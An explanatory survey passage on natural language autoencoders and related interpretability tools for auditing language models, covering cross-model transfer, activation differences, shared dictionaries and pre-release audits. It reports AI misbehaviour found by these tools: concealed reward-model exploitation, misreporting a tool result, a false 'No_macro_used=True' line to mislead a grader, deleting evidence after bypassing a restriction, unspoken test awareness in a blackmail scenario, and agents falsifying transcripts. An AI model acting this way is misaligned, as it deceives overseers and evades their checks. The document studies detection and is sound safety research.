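Auditors often need to examine a fine-tuned version of a model that already has an NLA. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied the released NLAs for four open models to 20 fine-tuned versions of each, all trained to keep a secret word. The table shows the average change in FVE from the original model to its fine-tuned versions:

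| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts asking for the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

It is unclear why reconstruction improved for some fine-tuned models. Llama's large drop in FVE is less serious than it looks, because its NLA started higher and still ended roughly level with the NLA for the original Qwen.

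To measure how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, Blasi Núñez and colleagues calculated

shift = |*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)|² / variance

after rescaling all activations to the same length. The variance is that of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. On prompts asking for the secret word, the median shift was 0.72 for Llama and 0.52 for Gemma-3-27B, yet Gemma lost far less FVE. The shift is therefore only a rough warning sign, but it is cheap to measure because it doesn't require generating any descriptions.

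Heavy further training of a model can make its NLA useless. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was trained on over 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code, differed so much from Qwen2.5-7B that the original NLA no longer worked. A light fine-tune for a more human conversational tone caused no significant change.

Even when FVE is good, the descriptions may not reveal what fine-tuning changed. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, however, unchanged verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions across twelve fine-tuned models, which is some evidence that descriptions can reveal such changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs built from early training snapshots of Claude also seem to work on the pretrained model and on other versions, although they did not study this carefully.

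Diffusion models of activations also transfer between versions of a model. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on the base version of Llama 8B and then used it on the instruction-tuned version. Replacing activations with denoised ones raised the tuned model's loss by 0.086, about two thirds more than the increase for the base model. With an SAE, the loss rose by 0.222, about an eighth more than for the base model. The diffusion model therefore transferred less well than the SAE but still raised the loss less. The gains in persona steering were also obtained with the instruction-tuned model.

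### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Someone with access to both versions of a model can also subtract their activations:

*Δ* = *h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)

Both activations come from the same token of the same prompt, so much of what they represent about the text cancels, leaving mostly the effect of fine-tuning.

An NLA's verbalizer is trained only on whole activations, so it might not be able to describe a difference. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". At the best token position, the descriptions mentioned the target word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when the activation for the word in the place of "woman" never produced the target by itself, the combination did so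 77–82% of the time, which suggests that the target was not just an association with one of the added words.

They then described the differences between each secret-keeping model and its original, using prompts unrelated to the secret. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the chat-format markers. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on these tokens are the same whatever the user writes. An auditor can therefore sometimes recover the secret without designing a prompt or having the model generate any text.

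For a given model, most such tokens reveal the word almost always or almost never, so it makes sense to check several tokens. It also helps to compare descriptions of different fine-tuned models, because the NLAs often produced "book" whichever model they were describing, so finding that word proves little.

Further reinforcement learning made the NLAs better at this task. Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept the reconstruction reward and added a bonus of 1 if a description contained the right word. They trained on analogies and six of the secret-keeping models, then tested on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

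On average, Qwen's descriptions also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something. For an auditor who doesn't know there is a secret, such a mention may be more useful than the word itself. The bonus also requires knowing the right word for each training example, which removes some of the advantage of learning without labels.

The same study compared methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. An AI agent used each method's output to work out what fine-tuning had changed and received a grade from 1 to 5:

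| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five questions to each model, no access to activations | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines Patchscopes, steering and reading the activation difference directly as token scores. It was the best method here and, because it needs no training, one of those that used the least compute. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the style of the text, such as a "blog-style article", and only sometimes mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent tended to treat the repeated remarks about style as the main finding.

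### Moving feature directions between models

Meng and colleagues also used their 27B verbalizer to label SAE features from Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The smaller models have shorter activations, so the directions do not fit. The researchers therefore trained an adapter for each small model that takes its activation *x* and predicts the 27B model's activation at the same token:

*A*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*

Training fits the matrix *W* and the vector *b* by minimising the squared prediction error on ordinary web text, without feature labels. The three models share a tokenizer, so their tokens line up exactly. Each layer used is about a quarter of the way through its model.

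A feature's direction *v* is not a whole activation, though. It is something to add to one. The mapped direction should therefore be the change in the adapter's output when *v* is added to an activation *h*:

*A*(*h* + *v*) − *A*(*h*) = (*Wh* + *Wv* + *b*) − (*Wh* + *b*) = *Wv*

The result doesn't depend on *h*, and *b* cancels. For example, if *W* turns (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (2*x*₁, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *b* is (5, 5) and *v* is (1, 0), the correct mapped direction is (2, 1). Applying the whole adapter to *v*, including *b*, would give (7, 6), which points mostly along *b*. Since *b* is the same for every feature, very different features would end up with similar directions.

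The table compares this approach with verbalizers trained on 24,000 labels for the small models' own features:

| Features from | Verbalizer | Training standard | Gold | Gold, start of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Own | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Adapter and 27B | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Adapter and 27B | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

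The gains for the 1B model are small enough to be chance, given 1,000 features in each of the first two test sets and 200 in the last. Meng and colleagues also used the last set to decide when to stop training the adapters, which favours the adapters in that column. The losses for the 4B model on the two larger sets are harder to attribute to chance. The adapter approach is still practical because it gets close to the small models' own verbalizers without any labels for those models' features.

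### One language model reading another

Li and colleagues found that transfer between unrelated models could fail almost completely. They trained Ministral-8B on LatentQA's data to answer questions about layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ministral's accuracy on the six kinds of factual question ranged from 0 to 0.20 and averaged about 0.08. A Llama verbalizer reading the same layer averaged about 0.61.

Patchscopes with an affine map from Llama's activations to Ministral's also averaged about 0.08. But Llama scored only 0.12 when it read its own activations with Patchscopes, so the low score is weak evidence against affine maps.

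Zhao and colleagues had much more success using Qwen3-4B to read other models. An adapter turns each activation into several vectors that Qwen receives in place of token embeddings. They first trained the adapter alone on 469,000 examples to produce vectors from which Qwen could reconstruct the source text. They then trained it together with a small add-on to Qwen on about 950,000 questions and answers. Qwen's average BERTScore was 0.369 when reading Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.379 when Llama read its own activations. Qwen could also read models from the Gemma and Yi families.

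For each further model, Zhao and colleagues could keep the add-on fixed and train only a new adapter. When they did this for Llama, using an add-on trained on Qwen's own activations, the score was 0.346.

Several differences could explain why Li and colleagues' transfer failed. LatentQA's dataset is fairly small, and Ministral had no separate training to align its inputs with Llama's activations. Zhao and colleagues found that skipping the alignment stage made every score worse. But they also used far more questions, different models and a different scoring method, so it is unclear from the two studies which difference mattered most. Meng and colleagues had an easier problem than either because their models were closely related and shared a tokenizer.

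Activations can be compared across models with different tokenizers. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, compare them only at points in the text where every model's tokenization ends a token. Each model has one adapter that maps its activations into a shared space and another that maps them back. They train the space on four models together and then keep it fixed, so a new model needs only its own pair of adapters.

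This let them use an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on other models. A classifier trained on descriptions of Qwen's activations identified which of nine categories, such as mathematics or toxicity, a text came from with 95.3% accuracy for Qwen and 84.9–94.4% for the five other models. Recognising such broad categories is a fairly easy test, and Denamganaï found that descriptions from an NLA for the same model conveyed the details of a conversation poorly.

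Before training, Kim and colleagues checked whether a simple linear map could match each candidate model's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B on the same texts. For every candidate, the matching succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and they kept only the models with the high rates. The good results therefore apply to models that passed this check.

### What translation can remove

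Translating activations has a more basic problem for auditing. Kim and colleagues train their adapters so that, for any text *x*,

translated activation of model A on *x* ≈ model B's own activation on *x*

Meng and colleagues' adapter has the same aim. If A has learned something about the text that B has not, training treats the difference as an error. A translator that achieved this aim perfectly would produce B's activation, so explaining that activation would reveal nothing specific to A.

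An experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates the risk. They gave Llama a sentence about which AI model it was, translated its middle-layer activation, and let Qwen's later layers continue from there. The combined model's output identified it as Qwen. Across pairs of models, the combined model's next token matched the second model's own 72–88% of the time. This is a good result for translation, since the second model can use the translated activation. But if translation doesn't preserve information about a model's identity, it might not preserve a hidden goal either.

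A real adapter is limited, and some differences between the models may pass through it. One could test this by fine-tuning A on facts that B doesn't know, as Li and colleagues did with invented biographies, and checking whether B's verbalizer reports them. Zhao and colleagues tested only questions about the input text. Their verbalizer did much worse at retrieving facts without the activations, so it does need them, but it could succeed without learning anything about how the other model differs.

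### Dictionaries shared between models

A shared dictionary would let researchers label a feature once and look for it in several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, give each model its own encoder and decoder but use one list of feature strengths for all of them. For model *j*, the reconstruction is

*x̂*⁽ʲ⁾ = *f*₁*d*₁⁽ʲ⁾ + *f*₂*d*₂⁽ʲ⁾ + …

The strengths *f*ᵢ are the same for every model, but each model has its own direction *d*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾. At each training step, the method computes the strengths from one randomly chosen model, and the decoders use them to reconstruct the activations of all the models. This encourages each feature to represent the same concept in every model. A later method, SPARC, forces the same features to be active in every model.

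According to *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both methods share only the feature numbering, since each model still needs its own encoder and decoder.

Kim and colleagues instead trained a single ordinary SAE on their shared space, with 32 features active at a time. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 active features matched. This also held for OLMo-2-7B, which was not used to train the SAE. One feature responded to numbers such as "two" and "three" in every model shown. However, the adapters had already learned to give different models similar vectors for the same text, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the models naturally use the same features.

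For an audit, the features that two models don't share may be more interesting. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that uses one dictionary for both models and gives each feature a direction in each model. A feature belongs to only one model if its direction in the other has length zero, but this almost never happens in an ordinary crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The reconstruction of A can use only A's features and the shared ones, and likewise for B.

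This guarantees that the dictionary has exclusive features, but not that they represent real differences. The reconstruction loss allows one of A's features to represent a concept that B also has, so a researcher would still need to check, for example with a probe, whether the concept is absent from B.

Sharing a dictionary between layers of the same model has had mixed results. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers. It reconstructed activations about as well as separate SAEs for each layer. However, a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected features to stay active in later layers once they switched on, because the residual stream carries information forward.

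There is much less evidence about transfer between language and vision. All the verbalizers described above were transferred between transformer language models. SPARC is also meant for comparisons between modalities, and *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* shows that a language model can answer questions about an image generator, but neither shows that a verbalizer trained on a language model's activations can be reused on an image model.

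## What the methods have contributed to model audits

An audit looks for unwanted behaviour in a model and its cause, usually before release. In a real audit nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so it is hard to tell how much a tool helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried NLAs on a model with a known secret as well as on Anthropic's own models before release.

### A model with a hidden objective

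The model with the secret is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. It has learned to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Its makers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

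The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the earlier study. Its tools varied between runs and included an NLA, an SAE, conversations with the target, and a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the auditor's report.

A report succeeded only if it established that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. An agent that noticed the chocolate and a dozen other odd behaviours would fail if it found nothing connecting them. It could succeed by naming the Oxford paper, by finding the documents, or by showing that the target's internals represent a behaviour as a reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the last option to an older rubric, which they thought gave too little credit to evidence from internals. The change seems reasonable, but it also favours NLAs, which produce this kind of evidence.

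Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the descriptions, most often at the token opening the assistant's turn, referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

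SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In previous work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model and failed with one that had never processed the synthetic documents. An SAE trained on the target's data may work partly as a search engine for that data. This time, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the SAE and the NLA only on generic text.

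The comparison is still not quite even. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford paper, while the SAE started without that knowledge. The verbalizer might therefore have supplied the idea of reward-model bias from its own knowledge, much as verbalizers gave invented people the nationality their names suggested.

The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but not reward models. This difference is evidence against the verbalizer drawing only on its own knowledge, because it should then have mentioned reward models at either layer. A more direct check would be to give the successful NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentions reward-model bias.

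The layer result is discouraging for auditors, though. The researchers chose the earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such hint about which layer to use, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model in their main evaluations.

Plain text search did as well when the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was close to a distraction. Agents with access to all the training data did worse. They seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there, so some of the NLA's benefit in that condition may come from making up for a poor search strategy.

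### From a Russian reply to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because NLA descriptions referred to Russian at earlier tokens and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

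The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

The model was settling on a language before there was any plausible cue for it, which suggested a fault in its training data. The researchers suspected that some examples paired an English translation of a foreign prompt with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. A model trained on these pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from tiny hints.

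This is some of the best evidence that NLAs are useful in practice, because the training data provided a check that did not depend on the NLA. The check confirmed that the suspected data existed, though only retraining without those examples would show that they caused the switching. It is also unclear how much the NLA was needed, because the case study did not include a second team working without one. People had to infer from "the model thinks the user is Russian" that "someone translated only half of the data", and a model that replies in the wrong language is already a reason to inspect multilingual training data.

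NLAs also helped to interpret why Opus 4.6 seemed to misreport a result. The user gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

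An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supports the claim that the model computed its answer, 491, in advance. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the original question, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output. The graph is much weaker evidence about whether the model was deceptive, since a model could compute 491 in advance and also intend to hide the conflict with the tool's output.

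### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

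To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A language model graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its descriptions indicated it. The language model's grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

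Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they checked whether the measure responds to three changes that should affect the belief:

- *Tests compared with real use.* The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, two counted as aware, or 4%.
- *Steering.* The researchers built a direction from the difference between a prompt that says the model is undergoing testing and a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
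- *More realistic prompts.* Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help reading the result. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Both coding transcripts that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA had probably picked up that subject rather than a suspicion of being tested, so the researchers treat 4% as roughly the false alarm rate. With only two cases in 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scores just above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary coding.

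The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader flags each description with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a transcript counts as aware is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and almost 40% when *p* is 1%. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise both figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

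The NLA's estimate of how often a model is aware of being tested can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly mentioned being tested. The remark took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed it. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the remark did not indicate awareness.

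All three checks fit the view that the NLA detects something related to tests, but they don't settle whether the model believes it is being tested. Steering puts information about testing into the activations, so the NLA's descriptions should mention testing if they reflect the activations at all. The other two checks alter the text, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies, and the NLA may only be detecting how artificial a prompt looks. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness only name a benchmark's format, which a model could recognise without concluding that it is being tested.

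One could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA to this because the model might lie, or might work out the answer only when asked. They acknowledge that a linear probe could have the same advantages.

### From research to system cards

System cards are reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Such methods affected how Anthropic interpreted the audit's results. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, which looked like an improvement. But according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without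 saying so. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, and predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used SAEs and a verbalizer for different jobs. According to *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of the model's system card, an automated pipeline monitored SAE features for reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), deception, evaluation awareness and distress in transcripts sampled during training. An SAE takes little enough compute for this, unlike a verbalizer. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, says that the auditors knew the verbalizer could confabulate but treated a concept that appeared consistently across positions as solid evidence. That may overstate the strength of the evidence, since a repeated claim can still be false.

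In one training transcript, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned one. Anyone who compared the line with the program would have noticed that it was false. The NLA added a possible motive, which is the hardest kind of claim to check.

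Bazzani and Mossing report two similar uses. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs turned up cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. In the other, an early version of Mythos Preview got around a restriction and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions called the removal an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

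By July 2026, analyses of a model's internals had a settled role in audits, which was to help readers decide how far to trust the behavioural tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports them in its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, next to tests for deliberate underperformance. Behavioural tests still supply most of the evidence about how the model acts.

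The newest figures come from the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages can't be compared with those from the 50-token method, which doesn't measure whether awareness affected the model's behavior.

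cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a fair criticism. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the audit underestimates the risk, and a count of transcripts can't show by how much. A judge's opinion that a reading is connected to a choice is also weaker evidence than an intervention, and Karvonen and colleagues found that activation tools did not help language models to predict the effects of changing a prompt. The Opus 4.6 audit did include runs in which researchers steered the model away from representing a test, which is a more direct way to find out.

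### Other laboratories

Most published audits that use verbalizers come from Anthropic, which also developed NLAs and trains the audited models. Its models often act as the auditor and the grader too, so agreement between auditor and grader may partly reflect shared assumptions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become more sceptical of SAEs. It had already published negative results for them on downstream tasks, meaning practical uses beyond reconstructing activations. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for safety and on which progress can be measured. The team did not reject looking inside models, and in a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet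 4.5 as one of the case studies that had influenced him.

Goodfire uses probes, a simpler tool, for a similar purpose. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it efficiently enough for real-time monitoring. A probe needs training examples of the behaviour, so it can't suggest an explanation that nobody has thought of. Transluce's predictive concept decoders have produced case studies on an open model, but these are research demonstrations, not pre-release audits.

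### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In the priorities statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey says his team's main directions include monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

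Another reason is a growing need to investigate after something has gone wrong. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

At least one major investigation has had to proceed without these methods. After a security incident involving AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026, outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability or activations in the investigators' report or in OpenAI's own. He thinks this is partly because the tools are still young, and cites the DeepMind team's view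 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long tasks. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model or saved activations, the investigators could not have used an SAE or a verbalizer.
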